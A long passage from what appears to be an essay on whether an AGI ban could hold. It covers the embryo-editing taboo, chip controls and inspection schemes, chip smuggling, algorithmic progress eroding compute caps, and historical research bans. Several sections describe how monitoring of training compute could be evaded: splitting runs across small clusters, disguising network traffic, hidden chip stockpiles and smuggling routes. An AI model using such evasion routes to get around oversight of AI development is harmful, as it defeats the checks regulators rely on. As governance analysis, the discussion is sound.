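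Embryo selection fails when every embryo must inherit the disease, for example when both parents have two faulty copies of the gene. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 genetic disorders, which estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve such couples. Sickle cell disease may put thousands of couples in sub-Saharan Africa in this position, but most could not easily afford fertility treatment. Berry told the audience in Berkeley that germline modification is therefore only for enhancement. The market for enhancement could be much larger, but traits such as intelligence depend on a great many genes, each with a small effect, and experts doubt that editing would improve them much.

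Safety is also an obstacle. The original form of CRISPR cuts both strands of the DNA, and in embryos this often causes large deletions or the loss of whole chromosomes. Base editing, a newer method, changes single letters without cutting both strands. In June 2026 Stepan Jerabek, Dieter Egli and colleagues showed that it worked efficiently on two genes in human embryos. CRISPR Medicine News' *Base Editing Rewrites Embryo Genomes Precisely* (2026) reports that experts called this a significant advance, while others worried that it would encourage companies to move too soon. Even with a much better editor, an embryo could be a mosaic, with different changes in different cells, and testing could miss some of them because a clinic can safely remove only a few cells.

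Norms are harder to measure. Undark reports that in a 2020 survey of 20 countries, majorities in every country approved of gene editing to treat a baby's serious disease, but majorities in 16 also called research on gene editing a misuse of technology. A journalist excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society has begun hearing from scientists who secretly favour editing embryos, though most are too timid to admit it. If many scientists secretly agree, the taboo is strong today but could weaken quickly once a few respected people speak up, as the taboo on geoengineering did after Paul Crutzen spoke out.

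These explanations are also hard to separate because norms help keep the method unsafe. Congress forbids federal funding for research that harms or destroys human embryos, so American scientists have had fewer chances to find and fix the method's safety problems. Korzekwa made the same observation about geoengineering.

The taboo on heritable editing probably explains less of its rarity than the long list of prohibitions suggests, though it does seem to keep away established companies and most of the best scientists. Two related technologies offer rough evidence for this, because people went ahead with each once it looked safe enough and somebody wanted it. Some American companies now sell tests that they say can predict an embryo's future height or IQ, so that parents can choose among their embryos. This appeals to the same wish for designer babies that makes people uneasy about editing,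 but it adds little physical risk to ordinary fertility treatment. Britain licensed mitochondrial replacement, which meets a medical need that embryo selection often cannot.

A better test would come if researchers solved mosaicism and raised several generations of healthy edited monkeys, because safety would then no longer explain the restraint. If Congress kept renewing its rider, and companies still stayed away from the Emirates, norms would be the main explanation. If the rules relaxed but only a few dozen couples a year applied, that would mean low demand had been the limit. A rush of customers would mean the danger had been holding people back. Reliable enhancement would test the norms most severely, since parents might then feel they had to edit their children to keep up with everyone else's.

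### A much weaker temptation than AGI

All of these explanations suggest that heritable editing is easy to give up. Preventive's $30 million is about what OpenAI and Anthropic together take in every two and a half hours. An edited child would take about twenty years to grow up and give a country any advantage, so no government has to fear losing a war because a rival edits embryos. Families who go without editing can usually use embryo selection instead, but nothing else would do what AGI is supposed to do. The companies best able to edit embryos want the ban to continue, while the companies closest to AGI have built their businesses on developing it.

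Some people support embryo editing because they worry about AI. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who helped organize the Berkeley meeting, told Undark that AI is pretty likely to destroy the world, and he hopes a more intelligent generation could handle it better. Children born in 2030 would begin their careers in the 2050s, so the plan can help only if something else delays AGI for decades.

He Jiankui violated the norm against heritable editing even though the temptation was weak. The twins whose embryos he edited were born about three years after scientists published the first experiments on editing human embryos, when nearly everyone in the field agreed that nobody should attempt a pregnancy. A single violation could do far more harm with AGI, because one uncontrolled system might endanger everyone, while the three edited children endanger nobody else.

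## Whether restricting computer hardware could hold AGI back

Training a frontier AI model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make, and a building that uses as much electricity as a town. He Jiankui, by contrast, edited embryos with tools that many biology laboratories already own. Restricting equipment is therefore a much more promising way to hold back AGI than to hold back embryo editing, at least for as long as AGI needs that many chips.

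### Few factories and large buildings

Chipmakers produce AI chips with machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines, which can weigh 165 tons. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to make nearly all the world's AI chips, which Nvidia, Google, Amazon and others design. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the fast memory in the chips. The Chinese company Huawei has a separate manufacturing chain and accounted for about 6 percent of AI chips in 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI.

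Large groups of AI chips are also hard to hide. Each chip continuously draws about 1,000 watts, as much as a running microwave oven. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) calculates that a cluster of 20,000 chips would use more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. The largest data centres cover several football fields and need permits and power connections. By one estimate, only about 140 existed in 2023.

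Sastry and colleagues argue that these facts make chips easier to govern than any other input to AI. An inspector can find a large data centre and count its chips. Whoever holds a chip can also stop other people from using it, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict the RSA method of encryption and failed. Skilled people are also hard to govern, because officials can't easily measure talent and democracies protect freedom of thought and association.

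Stopping people from training a dangerous model is also much easier than stopping them from using one. *The Closing Window* estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

Governments could keep an international register of chips, or make cloud companies report customers who rent large amounts of computing power. They could also limit how chips exchange data, so that large groups of chips could not train a single model, or make large training runs impossible without the consent of several parties. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these measures would be wise, and warn that such powers could invade privacy and concentrate control. To reduce these dangers, they recommend exempting small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing. That exemption makes sense if AGI needs a data centre, but it would defeat a ban if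 AGI needed only a small cluster.

### Checking what the chips did

Counting chips doesn't show whether their owners are training a forbidden model or a permitted one. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way for inspectors to tell the two apart.

While a model is training, each chip's memory holds part of the neural network. In Shavit's scheme, software built into the chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of that part. The owner would keep a transcript of every training run, containing the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the network. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, match each fingerprint to a transcript, and check that training according to the transcript produces that fingerprint. A fingerprint with no matching transcript would be evidence of a hidden run. Cryptography would let the owner pass these checks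 without revealing the model or the data.

Inspectors could catch a large training run by examining a small random sample of chips. If an illegal run used 1 percent of a country's chips, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the run used one chip in 10,000, inspectors would need to sample about 30,000 for the same chance. The method therefore suits the very large runs that frontier models now require.

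But inspectors can only sample chips they know about. By 2023 companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments might be unable to find them all. Shavit expects these older chips to matter less as faster ones replace them, but a ban that froze chip design would keep the old ones competitive.

A developer could also spread a training run across many clusters, each small enough to escape registration. *The Closing Window* suggests limiting the memory of unregistered clusters, or having internet providers look for the traffic such a run would create, though a competent adversary might disguise that traffic. Shavit's scheme leaves personal computers alone, because policing how people use them would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". The scheme is still only a design, and several of its technical problems are unsolved.

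### What export controls have achieved

The United States has tried to keep advanced AI chips out of China since October 2022. It tightened its rules in 2023. In April 2025 it extended them to the H20, a chip Nvidia sold specifically to the Chinese market, but it partly relaxed them later that year. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, calling it a big mistake to let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 to China.

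Many chips have reached China anyway. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI compute in China. Each H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 660,000 of them working together at full speed could reach California's regulatory threshold of 10^26 operations in less than two days.

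*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for chip-industry subscribers, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At the power use Sastry and colleagues give, that would be about 1.2 million H100s, near the top of Epoch AI's range. However, the 1.5-gigawatt figure includes chips from 2026, and newer chips do more work per watt.

Nanos and colleagues take their public evidence from customs records. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so only China's figures count equipment that travels through Malaysia as trade between the two. Some of this equipment is ordinary servers that China may legally buy. But units arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000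 on average, which they think only AI hardware can explain. They estimate the trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

Chinese companies have also obtained compute without smuggling. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that they could rent time abroad on chips they could not legally buy. A rule issued in November 2026 restricts exports to foreign data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from home. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that a gap in the earlier rules may have let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's advanced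 Blackwell chips without licences for 18 months, though some American officials deny that the gap existed.

The controls seem to have made compute scarcer in China. Chinese analysts cited in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) accept that tighter controls could partly limit the country's access to compute, but they expect Chinese companies to respond by switching to domestic chips faster. Tao also cites an American report that the gap between the two countries' best models could widen through 2027.

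A policy meant to keep the United States ahead can succeed despite heavy smuggling, but an AGI ban that let this many chips escape would fail. The American controls also give China a strong reason to build a supply chain that nobody else can shut off. That supply chain would make a later joint ban harder to enforce, because inspectors would have a second set of factories to watch. But under a joint ban, the Chinese government would help catch smugglers, which it has never done under the American controls.

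### How a limit wears away

Even a limit that nobody broke would weaken as chips improved. Suppose a tax or a shortage made compute ten times as expensive. Epoch AI finds that the computation a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.5 years. At that rate, the price would return to its old level after about 3.3 doublings, or a little over eight years. Governments could prevent this by stopping the few companies that improve chips, as dath ilan did.

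Progress in algorithms is harder to stop than progress in hardware, and it has been faster. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. The estimate comes from an equation, fitted to results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, that predicts a model's errors from its size, the amount of training data and its date. The effect of the date shows how much less compute a newer model needs to do equally well.

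At this rate, a cap set a thousand times below the computing power AGI needs would stop working once that requirement had halved ten times, which would take just under seven years. The confidence interval gives a range of about four to 12 years. If algorithms improved at a tenth of that pace, the cap would last about 67 years, but slowing progress that much would probably require laws against the research itself.

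Tightening the cap helps little. A cap ten thousand times below what AGI needs would last only 27 months longer than one a thousand times below, while slowing algorithmic progress tenfold would make any cap last ten times as long.

A secret laboratory with a fixed budget would benefit from cheaper chips as well as better algorithms. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that in a typical recent year, chips became 1.5 times better, investment in them grew 2.5 times and algorithms became three times more efficient. These gains multiply to about 11-fold a year, which would close a thousandfold gap in less than three years. If investment stopped growing, closing the gap would take 4.6 years, and if chips also stopped improving, it would take 6.3. On these figures, freezing both spending and chip technology would delay closing the gap by only about three and a half years. Dath ilan could expect more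 delay from slowing its chips because it also hid the idea of AGI and recruited many of the people likely to improve the algorithms.

Newer estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. Amodei guessed about fourfold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models that reached the same level with different amounts of compute and finds a median of about tenfold, but it has too few models for a reliable estimate. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest figure, which would mean that the compute needed to reach a given level halves every two months.

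Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the improvement may come from better data. Limits on hardware would not stop people from collecting better data or keeping the data they already had.

The highest estimates probably exaggerate how quickly a cap on AGI would fail, because they measure how fast developers catch up with models that already exist. Some of that progress comes from distillation, or training a small model on the output of a stronger one, and nobody would have an AGI to copy if the cap held. A commenter on MIRI's essay argued that 60-fold was too high for catching up but threefold was too low.

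### Whether a cap would also slow the algorithms

All these estimates come from years when developers were rapidly increasing the compute they used. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, present evidence that the two kinds of progress are closely connected. They trained small language models with and without individual improvements, and compared LSTMs, a leading design before 2017, with the transformers that replaced them.

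On small models, all the improvements they tested, including the switch to transformers, together cut the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9. But the transformer's advantage grew with scale, and they estimate that it was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and 352-fold at 2023 levels. In total they account for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, of which only a factor of about 2.6 came from improvements that help equally at every scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) converts that factor of 2.6 into a rate of about 9 percent a year.

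The table shows how long a cap set a thousand times below AGI's needs would last at each rate.

| Estimate | Yearly improvement | Time until the cap fails |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 60-fold | 1.7 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison | 10-fold | 3 years |
| Amodei's guess | 4-fold | 5 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold | 6.7 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all gains | 2.1-fold | 9.3 years |
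| Gundlach and colleagues, gains that don't depend on scale | 9 percent | about 80 years |

A cap on compute would block large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may also substantially slow algorithmic progress, because researchers could not test which ideas work well at forbidden scales.

Eighty years is still too optimistic, because a cap near today's legal thresholds would leave researchers far more compute than the models in this study used, so they could keep finding improvements that work at any permitted scale. The large gains are also extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and they depend heavily on one invention, the transformer. The study stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. Nobody has tested a real cap, but one would probably last longer than the seven years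 implied by Ho and colleagues and much less than 80.

If progress depends on scale, the end of a cap would also be more dangerous. An algorithm that looked useless below the cap could be very powerful above it, so whoever first broke the cap might get a much more capable system than they or anyone else expected.

### How little compute AGI might need

As algorithms improved, the authorities could keep lowering the cap on computing power until it reached machines that ordinary people own. How far they would need to lower it depends on the least compute that could produce AGI. The human brain gives a rough idea of that amount, since it is a working general intelligence.

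In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, quotes Carlsmith's estimates of the brain's computation. Between 10^13 and 10^15 signals cross the brain's synapses each second, and reproducing the effect of each one might take between 1 and 100 FLOP. Multiplying these ranges gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, with a middle value of 10^15 on a logarithmic scale. Thirty years, enough time for a person to grow up and learn a profession, is about 10^9 seconds. At the middle value, the brain performs roughly 10^24 FLOP in that time, with a full range of 10^22 to 10^26.

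The central figure, 10^24 FLOP, is a tenth of the European Union's threshold for regulating a model and a hundredth of California's. A hundred H100s running at full speed could perform that much computation in about four months, and they would cost $3.4 million at the 2022 launch price. If developers knew how to make a machine learn as efficiently as a person, they could train AGI while staying well below both thresholds.

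Nobody knows how, and the estimate of 10^24 FLOP leaves out everything evolution did to prepare the brain for learning. A commenter on Byrnes's essay also objected that the brain's signals are sparse and that graphics chips are poorly suited to running such circuits. But the estimate may be too high, because evolution may not have found the most efficient design.

Byrnes thinks that estimate is much too high. He prefers 10^14 signals a second at 1 FLOP each, then suggests dividing that by perhaps 100, because a program need not imitate neurons in detail. A laptop, for example, can multiply two numbers without simulating the circuits of a pocket calculator. Thirty years of learning would then take about 10^21 FLOP, which an Nvidia RTX 4090, the gaming card Byrnes uses as his example, could perform in under five months. The conclusion depends heavily on the factor of 100, which he admits he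 has not justified.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts that AGI will come from a new kind of AI, unlike today's language models, and that one gaming graphics card will probably be enough to train it from scratch. Tens of thousands of people could then build it, so he expects monitoring data centres to help only slightly. Yudkowsky, whom Byrnes quotes, would not be surprised if human ingenuity eventually got AGI to run on a home computer from 1995, though he says it might take a hundred or a thousand years to get close. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* disputes Yudkowsky's assumptions about how much more efficient than the brain a machine could be.

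Most researchers expect AGI to need far more compute than Byrnes does. Sastry and colleagues note that the compute used to train notable models grew 350 million-fold in about 13 years, and that the added compute reliably produced better models. They cite the AI pioneer Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that simple methods with more compute have repeatedly beaten clever designs with less. Ho and colleagues found that added compute had improved language models more than better algorithms had. Early in 2023, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that just running a human-level AI would take 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second, or about 300 H100s.

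So far, the most capable systems have come from very large clusters, and nobody has built a learning machine as efficient as the brain. This is a good reason to expect hardware controls to work against developers using today's methods, but a much weaker reason to expect them to work against methods that someone might invent in the next hundred years. Even Yudkowsky's slow timetable would be a serious problem for a ban meant to last indefinitely.

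### The chips Earth already has

Dath ilan apparently slowed its computers before powerful ones became common, so it had few powerful ones to track down. On Earth, the five largest chip designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a recent year.

Suppose inspectors found 99.9 percent of those 20 million chips, and the 20,000 they missed were as fast as H100s. Running together at full speed, the missing chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in 14 hours and 10^26 in two months. *The Closing Window* warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. It considers the wide spread of AI hardware effectively irreversible.

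If factories stopped making AI chips, the hidden ones would eventually wear out. Suppose half of them failed every five years. If the compute needed for a given result continued to halve every eight months, the surviving chips could each year do about 2.5 times as much useful work as the year before. But if algorithms improved at only a tenth of that rate, the amount of useful work the chips could do would fall by about 3 percent a year. A freeze on chip production could therefore become more effective over time only if algorithmic research had nearly stopped.

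Chips in legal use create a different problem, called a compute overhang. If a halt covered only training, companies could keep buying chips to run existing models. If their compute grew 50 percent a year, they would have 7.6 times as much after five years, and could use all of it for training on the day the halt ended. A government with a million H100s in monitored data centres could also end the halt suddenly by expelling the inspectors. It could then complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 28 hours, leaving other countries very little time to respond.

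Governments could lengthen this warning time by switching off or disconnecting the chips and letting inspectors from rival states check that they had done so. *The Closing Window* treats this as a last resort because it would end the chips' useful services. Closing the factories would be the safest kind of halt because it would prevent the overhang from growing, but it would also be the hardest to convince people was temporary, since companies would need years to rebuild production afterward.

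Byrnes gives the overhang little weight for a different reason. If a gaming computer is enough for AGI, the world already has far more hardware than AGI needs, and a few more years of production would change little.

### How much other computing would be lost

As long as AGI needs specialized chips, governments could restrict them without taking away people's phones and laptops. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used more than 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and more than 90 percent of the capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. But they used only about 12 percent of the most advanced processor silicon. A government that controlled the memory and packaging could stop most AI chip production while leaving nearly all other advanced chips alone. Some other products might become cheaper, since demand for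 AI chips raised the price of memory for phones, cars and game consoles in 2025.

Shutting down all AI chips would mostly remove services that people already rely on. Sastry and colleagues cite an older Nvidia estimate that 80 to 90 percent of its chips' AI work is running models, not training them. A cap on training would keep those services running but leave the chips available to anyone who later decided to break the cap.

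If AGI became possible on a gaming computer, these distinctions would disappear. The authorities would have to restrict processors people use for games, film-making and scientific simulations, and find those already in private homes. Customers had bought about 130,000 RTX 4090 graphics cards by January 2023, a few months after the card went on sale. Sastry et al. and Shavit both rule out controls on this scale, while dath ilan's leaders were willing to hold back everyone's computers.

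How soon a government on Earth would face that choice depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve. If AGI needed 10^26 FLOP today and the requirement halved every eight months, it would fall to Byrnes's 10^21 in about 11 years. At a tenth of that pace, it would take about 110 years.

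## Whether research on better algorithms can be banned

A limit on hardware would last ten times as long if algorithms improved a tenth as fast, so many people who want such a limit also want to restrict research on algorithms. Yudkowsky and Soares would make it illegal to publish clever new AI algorithms. In *Why a research ban?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they guess that this would deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations. They would leave the rest to police and intelligence agencies.

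The size of that remainder depends on how much skill the next discovery requires. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, that top AI conferences draw about 70,000 people, and that millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. One in a thousand would be five of the company researchers or 70 of the conference-goers, but 10,000 out of ten million people with basic knowledge. The police could keep track of five people, but tracking 10,000 would be much harder.

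In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects a ban to cut total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, a compute limit that would otherwise fail in 6.7 years would last 67 years at 10 percent of the effort and 670 years at 1 percent. But researchers often duplicate each other's work, so losing nine-tenths of them might slow progress by much less than nine-tenths. If the rate of progress were proportional to the square root of effort, the limit would last only about 21 years at 10 percent and 67 years at 1 percent.

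### Speech and small experiments

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that brings general-purpose AI significantly closer to superintelligence or greatly reduces the compute it needs. Governments could not fund such research or let anyone teach or publish it. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue, and an international body would adjust the boundary between banned and permitted research over time. *Article VIII*, an alternative text on the book's website, is broader because it restricts research into any kind of AI beyond machine learning.

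Critics object that this would police ordinary speech. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls the plan "astoundingly casual authoritarianism" and predicts that it would put the world on a permanent wartime footing. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that letting this research continue would eventually mean monitoring home computers, which they consider worse. Their argument is a good reason to prefer a research ban to universal surveillance, but only for someone who already thinks AGI must be stopped.

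The ban would also have to cover small experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 improvements that developers used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimated the compute each one required from the paper that introduced it. About half would have been possible with eight H100 chips, which cost roughly $250,000 in 2025. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 at full speed could perform in 11 hours.

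These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so they understate how much compute the discoveries required. The compute used to develop new methods has also grown about 2.5-fold a year. Small laboratories could probably keep finding promising ideas under a ban, but they would struggle to tell which ones mattered if Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale.

### Physicists stop publishing on fission

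In January 1939 physicists learned that uranium nuclei can split when neutrons hit them. Leo Szilard feared that Germany would use this to build a bomb, and he and a few friends asked physicists outside the dictatorships to hold back their results. American and British physicists were willing, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*, but the plan failed because one laboratory, Frédéric Joliot's in Paris, refused. Joliot's team doubted that everyone would keep such an unusual pact, and they stood to lose credit and funding to anyone who broke it. In April they published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, which led scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

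A second attempt succeeded in June 1940, as France was falling to Germany. The physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journal editors to send him papers on fission, and a committee of scientists decided which to withhold. Breit expected to publish them eventually with their original dates, so their authors would still get credit. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official history of the bomb project, stresses that the arrangement was purely voluntary. It was still nominally in force in June 1945, though by then most physicists had joined war work and had few papers to submit. The end of the war removed the reason for it. APS News (2024) describes the editor of the *Physical Review* seeking clearance to print the withheld papers on plutonium when fear of spies made everyone cautious.

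The most important secret may have been a measurement of carbon, which physicists withheld shortly before Breit's committee existed. In the spring of 1940, Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia University, asked Fermi not to publish the result, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. German scientists got the measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But the secrecy helped only because the Germans had made a mistake that the American paper would have corrected, and careful rivals would have found the right number themselves.

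In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from foreign journals, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. He concluded from this that the West was working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Stalin may never have seen the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. Soviet intelligence learned of the project anyway, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that Toby Ord draws a pessimistic lesson for AI from the failure of wartime secrecy. Ord expects the key ideas to leak even from a project as secure as Los Alamos, leaving rival teams close behind.

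### Secrets by default

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made most information about nuclear weapons and the production of their materials secret as soon as anyone, even a private citizen, thought of it. This "restricted data" rule is still in force after 80 years, but it has not kept the ideas secret. Early in 1946, before the act passed, some physicists sent a publisher a book on nuclear fission. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* quotes their claim that any physicist could have worked out its contents from Smyth's report and recent journals.

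In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued, and a federal judge blocked the article. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* describes this as one of the few such injunctions in American history. According to The Progressive's *Wrestling with Leviathan*, the government admitted that it had mistakenly declassified scores of documents at least as revealing as the article and put them on library shelves. After six months, a newspaper printed a letter from an amateur, Chuck Hansen, containing similar information. The government dropped the case, and the article appeared that November. *Government Gives Up Efforts to Suppress* reports that the case cost the magazine $150,000.

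The Supreme Court therefore never decided whether the rule violates the constitutional right to free speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls the Atomic Energy Act a ready precedent for classifying sensitive AI research, but a government that relied on it could face the same free speech challenge.

No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb because of Morland's article. A reader would still have needed a working fission bomb to set off the larger explosion, and plutonium or enriched uranium. Those materials were scarce, so restricted data could leak without disaster. A leaked AI algorithm would be similarly harmless only while the chips to run it were scarce.

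### Cryptography gets out

In 1976 and 1977, American academics published methods that let strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. An employee of the National Security Agency warned a professional society that publishing such work might break weapons export rules. The government also imposed secrecy orders on some inventors, but withdrew two of them in 1978 after public outcry. It then relied mainly on export controls, which classed strong encryption software as a munition.

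The controls weakened the encryption in products that American companies sold abroad, but the research continued. Anyone with a computer could test the methods, and foreigners could read the papers and write their own software. When Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program in 1991, copies soon spread overseas. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then gave up. By then banks and internet companies needed encryption to do business, and in 1996 a federal court ruled that the Constitution protects computer code as speech. The government took commercial encryption off the munitions list that year and dropped most of the remaining limits in 2000. Scher and colleagues cite these controls as a precedent for containing AI research, but the controls are better evidence that such containment fails.

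British intelligence mathematicians had worked out the main methods of public-key cryptography by 1974, and the government kept them secret until 1997. But the secrecy gained Britain only about three years, because American researchers discovered the same methods independently.

### The Soviet Union stops genetics

Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist, rejected the existence of genes and promised Stalin quick improvements in farming. His rivals began losing their posts in the 1930s. The police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. In August 1948 Lysenko announced that the Communist Party had endorsed his views, and the government effectively outlawed genetics. Officials closed laboratories, withdrew textbooks and destroyed stocks of experimental fruit flies. By a common estimate, about 3,000 biologists lost their jobs.

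The Soviet ban on genetics worked because the government controlled every university post, journal and research budget. Geneticists had no other employer to turn to, and they had good reason to fear arrest. But the government made an exception for work it needed. It kept the geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky studying the effects of radiation for the nuclear programme at a secret laboratory in the Urals.

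The Soviet suppression of genetics eased after Stalin's death in 1953 but ended only after Lysenko's last protector, Nikita Khrushchev, fell from power in 1964. Meanwhile, researchers in Britain had discovered the structure of DNA, and Soviet scientists could see how far behind they were. Within ten years of Khrushchev's fall, the government was spending heavily on the new genetics to make biological weapons.

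### Stopping papers and stopping research

| What governments or scientists suppressed | How long | Equipment the research needed | What happened to careers and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| American papers on fission | About 6 years | Laboratories, then huge factories | They moved into a secret project |
| Nuclear weapon designs | 80 years so far, with leaks | Little for the ideas, huge factories for the bombs | They stayed in government laboratories |
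| Strong cryptography | About 20 years | A computer | They grew |
| Soviet genetics | About 16 years | An ordinary laboratory or field | They left the field |

In all four cases, rivals beyond the restriction's reach kept working, so research never stopped worldwide. Only Lysenko's campaign halted most of the research within a country. Breit's committee kept papers from being published, but the scientists who wrote them went on to build the bomb. The rules on restricted data were never meant to stop the government's own weapons research. If an AI ban stopped only publication, research could similarly continue inside companies and armies.

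The physicists could keep quiet because there were few of them. Nearly every important American physics paper went through one editor, John Tate, and most of those involved feared Hitler. AI researchers are far more numerous, can post their work online without an editor, and disagree about whether AGI is dangerous.

Removing jobs and funding from the field looks like the most effective measure, and it need not involve Lysenko's methods. Most researchers want a legal job with a salary, and few investors would fund a crime. Scher and colleagues also suggest paying researchers to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for former Soviet weapons scientists. In 1940, Szilard similarly proposed extra pay for young physicists who gave up publishing. But if the displaced researchers moved into permitted AI work, they would keep the skills that forbidden research requires.

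### The ban in 2026

A ban that began now would come too late to hide much. Developers have published most of the basic methods of modern AI, and Scher thinks outsiders can learn enough from open research to stay perhaps several months behind the leading companies. Many developers have also released their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, and anyone with a copy can run or modify the model. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained by mid-2025 with more compute than their treaty would allow. They concede that nobody could stop people from using the released ones, and their treaty would prohibit only large amounts of further training. Without something like dath ilan's Great Screen, which also hid the past, a ban could at best stop public knowledge from growing.

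A ban would also have to apply nearly everywhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. A worldwide ban would avoid the pressure that helped end the Soviet ban, because no foreign laboratory could show people what they were missing.

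Under a treaty, inspectors would try to find secret research through interviews, auditors, whistleblowers and checks on the code that large data centres run. Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the best means of finding hidden projects. This fits the history of the Soviet biological weapons programme, whose true size the West learned from a defector. Scher also warns that governments could use the same monitoring for political repression.

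### When AI systems do the research

All these methods assume that people do the research. AI systems already do part of it, and Scher expects that they may do most or all of it by the time any treaty takes effect. Suppose a ban left 100 of 10,000 researchers at work. If each could direct AI systems that did the work of 100 researchers, the total effort would return to its level before the ban, as long as they had enough chips.

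Automation would also undermine deterrence. Managers can still fear prison, but the AI systems they use have no careers to lose, and authorities can't interview them or offer them asylum as they can with human scientists. A secret project with few human employees would also have fewer potential whistleblowers. Copies of a capable model are much harder to find than people, especially if the model can run on an ordinary computer.

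Enforcement would become easier in one respect, because monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a person. Inspectors could use software to check whether models in large data centres were working on forbidden research, or allow only approved models to run there. However, nobody can yet reliably determine the limits of a model's abilities, so inspectors might approve one that could do the forbidden research.

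Scher points out that forbidden research now needs both experts and compute, but would need only compute once AI systems could replace the experts. If inspectors missed a data centre today, a shortage of skilled people could still protect the world for a while. After automation, that data centre could also run the AI systems that do the research, so a ban on research would work only as well as the controls on chips.

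## Whether a competent civilization would keep a ban for centuries

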